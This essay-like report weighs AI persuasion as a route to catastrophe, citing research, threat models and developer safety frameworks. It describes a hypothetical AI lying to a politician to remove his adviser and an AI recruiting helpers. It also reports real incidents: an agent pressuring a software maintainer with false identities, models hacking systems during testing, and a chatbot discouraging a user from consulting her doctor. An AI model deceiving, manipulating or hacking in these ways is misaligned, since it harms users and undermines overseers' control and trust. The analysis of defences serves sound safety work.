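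Any of this can happen without companies intending it. Users give better ratings to answers that agree with them, and developers use such ratings in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on conversations in which users invited Claude to take over their judgement. Selecting the answers it scored highest had little effect on whether Claude did so.

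This matters for the question of catastrophe because a flatterer takes each user further in the direction she was already going. One comes to believe that she is a prophet and another that his neighbours are spying on him. The harm can be severe, but the flattery doesn't steer users towards a shared goal. To get an engineer to approve something, a system would have to move her towards that decision, whatever she thought at the start.

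Companion apps are a small example of influence with a specific goal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six such apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, including guilt and role-played physical restraint. These tactics kept people engaged for longer, but keeping someone in a conversation is very different from getting her to do something dangerous.

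A hostile system might combine the two kinds of influence. It could agree warmly with users whose ideas served its purpose and stay neutral with everyone else. With millions of users, it wouldn't need to change anyone's mind. Nobody has caught a system doing this, and the behavior would be hard to distinguish from ordinary sycophancy.

### The politician and the adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, by Cody Rushing, describes an AI that sets out to turn a politician against his longtime adviser. The AI builds its case over a month, and when the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, it shows him the weakest it can find. He remembers that the AI has been wrong before, but it is the most capable adviser he has. Rushing thinks most such lies would prompt even less reflection, because they would look like the AI's earlier surprising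 claims that had turned out to be true.

The AI in this story is far more capable than any in the experiments. Rushing imagines systems that speed up AI research a hundredfold and outperform people at every job that can be done remotely.

AI systems will have access to officials, even if governments are slow to adopt technology. Rushing points out that in January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. We can't infer much from this about how much weight officials will give these systems.

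He also considers the objection that people resist beliefs that don't serve their interests. He lists what usually makes people believe a claim, including the source's record, the views of colleagues and authorities, repetition, and the prospect of personal gain. Nearly everything on the list would favour the AI. For example, it could tell the politician that dropping the adviser would help him get re-elected. The exception is a habit of seeking the truth, but he expects that most officials won't make the effort.

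The lie might still be exposed, either by the people it harms or by a rival AI. Rushing replies that the politician's AI chooses and summarises much of what he reads, so protests may never reach him, and that a rival system might collude or never see the lie. He also compares the situation to tobacco executives, who maintained for years that smoking was safe, but the comparison is weak because they were paid to say so and may not have believed it. A longtime adviser would also be harder to silence than a stranger, since he has years of good advice to point to and could walk into the politician's office. The scenario is plausible, but a lot would have to go right for the AI.

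### Deference and persuasion

One commenter on the essay compares AI systems to technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field. Politicians trust some advisers too much and others too little, and democracies survive. The commenter expects AI advice to cause similar trouble unless the simple default choices become catastrophic and decision-makers can no longer understand the issues, even with help from rival advisers.

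Rushing answers that human advisers have done limited damage because each could influence only a few decision-makers, who still did most of the thinking themselves. An AI could advise many of them at once and take over much of that thinking. The commenter agrees that decision-makers would be strongly tempted to defer to such a system, but calls this a problem of competence and finds it odd to describe it as persuasion. Rushing had already conceded that the AI might not need to be very good at persuasion.

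If an AI's lie leads a politician to dismiss a loyal adviser, the AI has persuaded him in the broad sense of the word, whether it wrote a brilliant speech or a one-line memo. Distinguishing between the two would change what we call this particular lie, but not its effect.

A system that people trust because of its track record can be dangerous even if it argues poorly. It might lose every debate in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and still convince people with a short memo, if its last thousand memos were right. A developer that tested only for persuasive skill would miss this danger. Training the system to argue less forcefully wouldn't help, and neither would warning users about its rhetoric. Because users defer to the system for its competence, developers can't remove the temptation to defer without making the system less useful.

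Deference can also do harm when nobody is scheming. Another commenter mentions that police in the West Midlands of England banned Israeli football fans from a match, citing evidence that included an earlier visit to Britain by the team. An AI system had invented the visit, and the police took its output as fact without needing to be persuaded.

As the commenter points out, the engineer can always refuse a program, but the politician has no safe option, because keeping the adviser would also be dangerous if the accusation were true. Ignoring cheap talk protects people who have a safe choice to fall back on, which an adviser's clients often lack.

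Persuasive skill would still matter whenever somebody objected. If the accused adviser produced his own evidence, a more persuasive AI would answer it more convincingly. But a client who trusted the AI would already be much more inclined to believe it over the adviser.

### The defences a listener keeps

An independent check works best when the claim is about a definite fact and the AI can't influence the evidence. The West Midlands police, for example, could have looked up whether the match had ever taken place. A politician can't look up whether his adviser is loyal, but he could ask to see the adviser's memos instead of relying on the AI's summary.

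A second system from another developer is less likely to share the first one's hidden aims, but it may have the same faults. The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*, a Russian report on the Wan case, mentions a comparison that researchers in New York and London made in April 2026. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini tended to support users' delusions, including when users asked about giving up psychiatric medication, while Claude and GPT-5.2 broke off such conversations and advised users to seek help. If a GPT-4o user had sought a second opinion from one of the other developers' systems, only Claude would have been likely to warn her, and she would soon have found a system that agreed with her if she kept asking.

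Human advisers can know things that no chatbot does, and they may care what happens to the person asking. Wan's neurologist told The New York Times that, given her history, he would not have considered reducing her medication. A single conversation with him might have been enough to dissuade her, but according to the lawsuit, ChatGPT discouraged her from talking to him. Advice to keep something from the people best placed to object should count as a strong warning sign, whatever reasons are given for it.

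Human advice is also less useful if the advisers got it from the same AI. As a simple precaution, they can write down their own views before they see the AI's. In a related proposal, Rushing suggests that governments avoid large shared memory banks, to make it harder for copies of one AI to coordinate what they tell different officials.

All of these defences depend on someone remembering to use them, and Rushing observes that the AI needs to succeed only occasionally, while people may have to stay vigilant all the time. A rule requiring verification before high-stakes decisions would make vigilance easier. Suppose an official acts on 1,000 AI recommendations a year, and her staff can check 50 of them, catching a false one 90 percent of the time. If they choose which to check at random, they have a 4.5 percent chance of catching any particular lie. If a rule directs them to the 50 most consequential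 decisions, they have a 90 percent chance of catching a lie about any of those.

The other 950 recommendations would then go unchecked, which helps a system that can reach its goal through many small lies. If the staff reserved ten of their checks for a random sample of the less important decisions, they would have about a 17 percent chance of catching at least one of twenty small lies. That chance is low, but a single proven lie might destroy all the trust the system had built up.

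Unlike personal caution, a rule also keeps cautious officials from losing out to faster colleagues, because everybody has to verify the same decisions. But it doesn't bind rival governments, and the pressure to waive it would be strong in a crisis. Checkers may also come to approve decisions without real scrutiny, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, though they are more likely to stay alert if they examine 50 decisions a year instead of 1,000.

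Any such rule fails if the official lets her AI decide which decisions count as high-stakes.

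## Whether persuasion could lead to catastrophe

An official who trusts her AI too much may make a terrible decision, but one bad decision is rarely a catastrophe. No experiment can show whether persuasion could cause a catastrophe, so the evidence consists of threat models (step-by-step accounts of how something could go wrong) and people's judgements about how likely the steps are. The probabilities they give are guesses, and the reasons behind them matter more.

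The table gives rough judgements of what an AI would need on each of four routes.

| Route | People it must move | How far | For how long | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few powerful people | Perhaps 5 to 50 | To approve something they would normally question | Hours to months | Access to them, and the skill to use what they approve |
| Recruited helpers | A handful to several thousand | To take serious risks, unless they don't know what they are helping with | Weeks to years | A workable plan, money and a way to coordinate them |
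| Mass opinion | Millions | A little in a close election, otherwise a lot | Until the vote, then for years | A leader willing to end self-government or lift controls on AI |
| Locked-in ideology | Most of a population | Hardly at all, if they already believe it | Generations | Control over which AI systems and other sources people use |

An AI that everybody consulted could use any of these routes, because it would already be talking to the officials, workers and voters concerned.

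### A few powerful people

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a risky new model needs. The company's leadership can reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. An AI that wanted weaker safeguards might therefore have to convince only a dozen people, and only until they signed off. They may also be easier to convince than most, since people who run AI companies tend to expect AI to turn out well and to think highly of what they have built.

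An AI that the leadership trusted might be able to plant flaws in the code that the company's models write for other firms, or start recruiting among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users. But it would have to do so secretly and skilfully, and the leadership's trust wouldn't help much once an engineer found the flaws. If the chief executive suddenly wanted to drop a safeguard, staff could also object, resign or talk to the press.

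Sceptics also stress that societies adapt. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, so even the most skilled political operators may depend on luck. The usual reply is that an AI could also wait for a crisis, and that mass unemployment caused by AI might create one. But waiting would be harder for an AI than it was for Lenin. Developers replace their models every few months, so an AI that waited ten years would need dozens of successors to share its aim, and people would have those ten years to notice that aim.

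### Recruited helpers

Recruiting helpers doesn't depend on how the average person responds. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI can recruit one in every 10,000 people it contacts. If it contacts 10 million people, it gets

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 helpers.

Everyone else can ignore it completely, and it still has its thousand. Resistance in the average listener therefore doesn't close this route.

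People who refuse can report the approach. If one contact in 1,000 does so, there will be ten reports for every recruit. The average number of helpers the AI gains before the first report is the recruitment rate divided by the reporting rate, which is 0.1 here. For that average to reach ten, the reporting rate would have to fall to one contact in 100,000.

Reports stop the AI only if somebody acts on them, and a complaint about a strange chatbot could get lost among the thousands the FBI already receives about AI and fraud. The AI could also choose its targets. If one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million people who seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT would help, it could gain 1,200 helpers by approaching only this group, with about an eighth as many contacts. Attached users may also be less likely to report the AI.

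Most recruits would be of little use. Suppose one in 50 has a skill the plan requires, such as running a laboratory or administering a network, and one in four of those keeps going for months. That leaves five of the thousand helpers. Five competent people who trusted the same AI might achieve a lot, because it could plan for them, check their work and settle their quarrels. But if each of them has a 5 percent chance per month of confessing, leaving or getting caught, the chance that all five last a year is less than 5 percent. The AI could limit the damage by never telling them about each other, but it would then have to coordinate all their work itself.

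Some helpers wouldn't need much persuading. A courier may think he is delivering ordinary supplies, and a freelancer may take a fee for writing software that looks harmless. Payment isn't strictly persuasion, but an AI with money could pay for most of the work and persuade only the few people who had to know more. Its plan would still have to get past suppliers, banks and employers who watch for suspicious orders and payments.

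### Mass opinion and its owners

To move mass opinion, an AI would have to reach millions of people, and even a good texting campaign might shift average opinion by less than a tenth of a point. That could tip a very close election, but the result would be catastrophic only if the winner then ended self-government or lifted the controls on AI, and courts, parliaments and armies allowed it.

Persuasion tools could also make society worse at handling other dangers. If they help every faction keep its supporters and intensify its quarrels, voters may take longer to agree that AI systems need controls, or to notice that the controls have failed. This is probably the most likely way for mass persuasion to contribute to a catastrophe, because it requires neither a plot nor a large change in anyone's views. This idea is also very hard to test. People have blamed the printing press for religious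 wars and radio for fascism, but both also spread true ideas.

The quiz experiment gives some support to the optimistic view that truth will benefit once every side has such tools, but the conspiracy experiments give it little.

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher McKenna cites Sperber and Mercier's work on vigilance and doubts that AI will ever persuade much better than people do. McKenna worries instead about quantity. Whoever can afford to build these systems can produce arguments on a huge scale, so a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", meaning the arguments a society draws on when it discusses important questions. This concern remains even if the arguments are genuine and the owners believe their conclusions, because listeners would still hear only a selection.

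Small open models weaken this worry a little, because anyone can run a fairly persuasive one on a laptop, but very few organisations can reach a hundred million people with one. McKenna's argument is therefore strongest for companies whose assistants people already use, and it doesn't depend on models becoming more persuasive.

### An ideology that nobody leaves

Barnes describes a slower danger in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Many people want their beliefs to last and spread, and ideologies that encourage this tend to grow. At present they spread imperfectly because children drift away from their parents' beliefs, converts misunderstand doctrines, and facts contradict false claims. Highly persuasive AI could remove much of this resistance, so that an ideology's success would depend less on whether it was true and more on how aggressively it spread. People would then have a reason to keep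 their families away from AIs that promote rival ideologies. Barnes thinks the extreme outcomes are stable authoritarianism or groups so isolated that they can no longer cooperate.

Small differences in retention compound over generations. If an ideology keeps 90 percent of its followers in each generation and gains no converts, 35 percent of the original following remains after ten generations. If AI tutors and companions raised retention to 99 percent, 90 percent would remain. The AI could do this without converting anyone, by keeping existing followers from changing their minds. Persuasion experiments provide little evidence about this effect because they measure how much an AI can change people's views, not how well it can keep those views from changing.

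Most people might want an AI to help defend their beliefs without wanting to make those beliefs permanent. The counterargument is that people copy whatever earns respect in their group. If a few members prove their loyalty by letting an AI shut out opposing views, others may do the same to avoid looking half-hearted. A government could also impose such a system, but it would have to keep out foreign sources and keep its own officials in agreement for decades. Ideology is therefore the slowest of the four routes and gives people the most time to object, although each generation that grows up inside the system is less likely to do so.

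### How persuasive an AI could become

Barnes estimated in 2021 how likely three kinds of persuasive AI were to become possible.

| Kind of AI | What it would achieve | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | People hear that it may lie or show them fake evidence, then talk to it for as long as they like. Half of them come to trust it above other sources for at least the next few days. | 15% |
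| Companion | After some months, half of its users have an emotional bond with it. It influences their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. | 30% |
| Assistant | Half of its users prefer its advice to their friends' on questions they can't check, and let it filter the information they receive. | 30% |

For each estimate, Barnes asks whether about $100 million of extra effort could produce such an AI at least a year before AI systems can carry out long-term strategic plans. She calls the numbers "very made-up". A low estimate may just mean that she expects strategic AI to come before such an AI or soon after it, not that she thinks such an AI is unlikely ever to exist.

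Even the strongest kind of persuasion wouldn't have to change people's minds permanently. Barnes points out that an AI could persuade people to trust it and come back before the effect wore off. The fact that attitude shifts fade over ten months is therefore less reassuring for an AI that people consult every day than for one they use once.

She also calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute conversations and report their opinions afterwards. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used in their persuasion training, which improved the companies' own chatbots by less than a point. Far more data might produce a much better persuader, or there might be little left to learn.

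Some sceptics think persuasion has a low skill ceiling, so even a very capable AI would not be much more persuasive than the best humans. In noughts and crosses, a genius can do no better than a careful child, while in chess a few players beat everybody else. Unlike chess, persuasion has no fixed rules or clear results, it involves more luck, and the target may resist. Famous politicians usually rose to power only once, in favourable circumstances, so it is hard to tell whether they were talented or lucky. Humans also evolved under strong pressure to persuade each other, so there may be less room to improve on human ability in persuasion than in mathematics.

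On the same view, successful salespeople depend mainly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. An AI can do both cheaply, so a low ceiling on persuasive skill would be less reassuring.

Others reply that the limit on persuasion may be low for speeches but much higher for private conversation. A speech has to suit a whole crowd, while an AI could read everything a person had written online and exploit contradictions in what she wants. The evidence for this is weak so far, because personalisation has added less than a point to attitude shifts in large experiments.

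An AI might also combine the methods of many human persuaders. Suppose ten styles of persuasion each work on 5 percent of people, independently. An AI that mastered all ten could persuade about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even if it used each style no better than a human does. But it would have to know which style to use on each person, because a failed attempt may put the listener on guard.

The contest with elite debaters partly supports both sides. AI won, so the best humans have not reached the limit of persuasion, but it seems to have won mainly by saying more. Even if no one can achieve much with fifty words, a system that can write three hundred in a second could still have a large advantage.

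### A sincere adviser with a mistaken philosophy

Barnes came to think she had focused too much on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before strategic AI. The greater risk may be that developers make AI systems that do what people intend, but people still can't judge the arguments the systems give them. An AI could then sincerely recommend a mistaken moral theory and persuade nearly everyone to build a civilisation on it.

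Looking for hidden motives wouldn't help, because the AI wouldn't have any. People also couldn't test the theory by running it on an isolated machine, as the engineer can with a program. An AI might be able to prove that certain moral principles contradict each other, but it couldn't prove which of them to give up.

Ordinary training could make the problem worse. Suppose a company asks philosophers to grade 100 of an AI's arguments, of which 20 are sound. If the philosophers approve 90% of the sound arguments and 60% of the flawed ones, they approve 18 sound arguments and 48 flawed ones. Training on these grades would still slightly favour sound arguments, but it would also reward whatever made the 48 flawed ones convincing.

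One possible remedy is to penalise the AI whenever graders approve an argument that the developer can prove is wrong. This would discourage convincing errors in areas such as logic, where proofs exist. But the AI might learn to be careful only in those areas, and the dangerous questions are the ones without proofs. It might also learn to hide its mistakes better.

Scott Alexander's policy of ignoring clever arguments would protect people here, but if everyone had followed it in the past, nobody would have listened to the first arguments against slavery. A slower compromise is to make no irreversible decision based on a new moral argument, however good it seems, and to leave later generations free to reject the argument. This preserves the chance to correct a mistake but delays some real improvements.

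### Comparisons with misalignment

People disagree widely about how dangerous AI persuasion is compared with losing control of misaligned AI. In one online exchange, a participant accepted figures of about 10 percent for a catastrophe from misaligned AI and 0.1 percent for one from persuasion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. The other participant thought misalignment was only one to five times as dangerous as persuasion. Barnes estimates that it is perhaps ten times as dangerous.

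The participant with the low estimate argued that a catastrophe would require people to choose to make AI very persuasive, defences to fail, and the damage to be large enough to destroy humanity's prospects. The participant also saw persuasion as one of perhaps as many as 300 speculative dangers that seemed about equally plausible, and they couldn't all be likely. A society that coped so badly with persuasion would, in this participant's view, probably succumb to something else anyway.

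This last reason depends on how one counts. The 0.1 percent includes only catastrophes that would not have happened if people had solved the problem of persuasion and everything else had stayed the same. Suppose persuasion plays a large part in 2 percent of possible futures, all of them catastrophic, but something else would have caused a catastrophe anyway in nine out of ten of these. By this method, the risk from persuasion is 0.2 percent. That is the right number for judging how much a solution would help, but it understates how often persuasion would be involved.

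Barnes has the same difficulty. She says one could also describe about a quarter of misalignment catastrophes as having a large component of persuasion across society, and nearly all as involving some deception. If the total risk from misalignment were 10 percent, her tenfold ratio would put the risk from persuasion as a separate problem at 1 percent, but the risk of a misalignment catastrophe with a large component of persuasion across society would be 2.5 percent.

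An AI that talks the engineer into giving it network access would probably count as misaligned in all these estimates, so we can't use them to work out how much safer we would be if she were impossible to persuade. Someone can consistently think that persuasion is a minor risk by itself and that her resistance to it matters a great deal.

### What developers watch for

OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of the main dangers it tracked. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would have reached the old framework's highest level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A model that could recruit one person in 10,000 or win over a dozen executives would have fallen far short of that level.

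In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

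OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria. That is reasonable for most influence campaigns, because their effects build up slowly and people can expose and answer them. It is less convincing for a locked-in ideology, which would be very hard to remedy, though nobody knows how to measure whether a model could create one. thezvi accepts that society must handle much of the problem but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revision as a whole.

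The framework still covers part of the danger under another name. OpenAI studies, but doesn't formally track, a model's ability to carry out a long plan without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or information, as the system looking after the company's servers would do to the engineer.

A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and the only one without capability levels that OpenAI can test for. OpenAI says that its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Such monitoring can catch a customer who runs fake accounts, but it is much less likely to catch a model that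 influences OpenAI's own staff before release.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Google also told Axios that it had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm is reasonably likely to result.

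Google calls this threshold exploratory and may change it substantially. For models that reach it, the company recommends the same security against theft as for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. It argues against costlier protection because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. This argument resembles the sceptics' claim that societies adapt, and it has the same weakness if the AI needs to persuade only a few people.

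The threshold also concerns people who misuse a model. Google addresses models with aims of their own under a separate level, which covers those that might evade basic oversight and significantly undermine human control. Persuading an overseer could count as evasion, but a company that tested only for technical ways around its monitoring would miss it.

These rules may change again. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its model Astra neared the critical level for hacking. In October, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, human agency is one of the new version's five values, and models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI concedes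 that its current models don't yet fully follow the new version.

### Whether models will try

A model that can persuade people may still refuse to do it for harmful ends. Google DeepMind (2026) therefore measures both how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how often a model attempts it (propensity). In 2025 the research group FAR.AI focused on attempts, asking models to argue for harmful positions in conversations with a simulated listener and recording whether they tried, regardless of what the listener ended up believing. Many models, including some from leading companies, often tried, and prompts designed to get around safety training could make attempts more common.

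These results mainly concern misuse, since the models were following instructions. Arguing for terrorism on request doesn't show that a model has a goal of promoting it, and a model that refuses might still manipulate its overseer to achieve some other goal.

Tests that let the model choose its method are more relevant to misalignment. Gemini sometimes used manipulative tactics even when Akbulut and colleagues gave it only the goal of persuading people. The agent that used false identities to pressure a software maintainer is more worrying because it deceived a person whose approval it needed. It failed, but an agent that can make thousands of such attempts could fail often and still succeed sometimes.

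In the most serious incidents of 2026, AI systems relied on hacking. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its own models had broken into real systems during testing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. This fits the view that persuasion is a weaker route than hacking, but the developers were testing hacking skills at the time, so the models had the tools to break in and little reason to ask anyone for permission.
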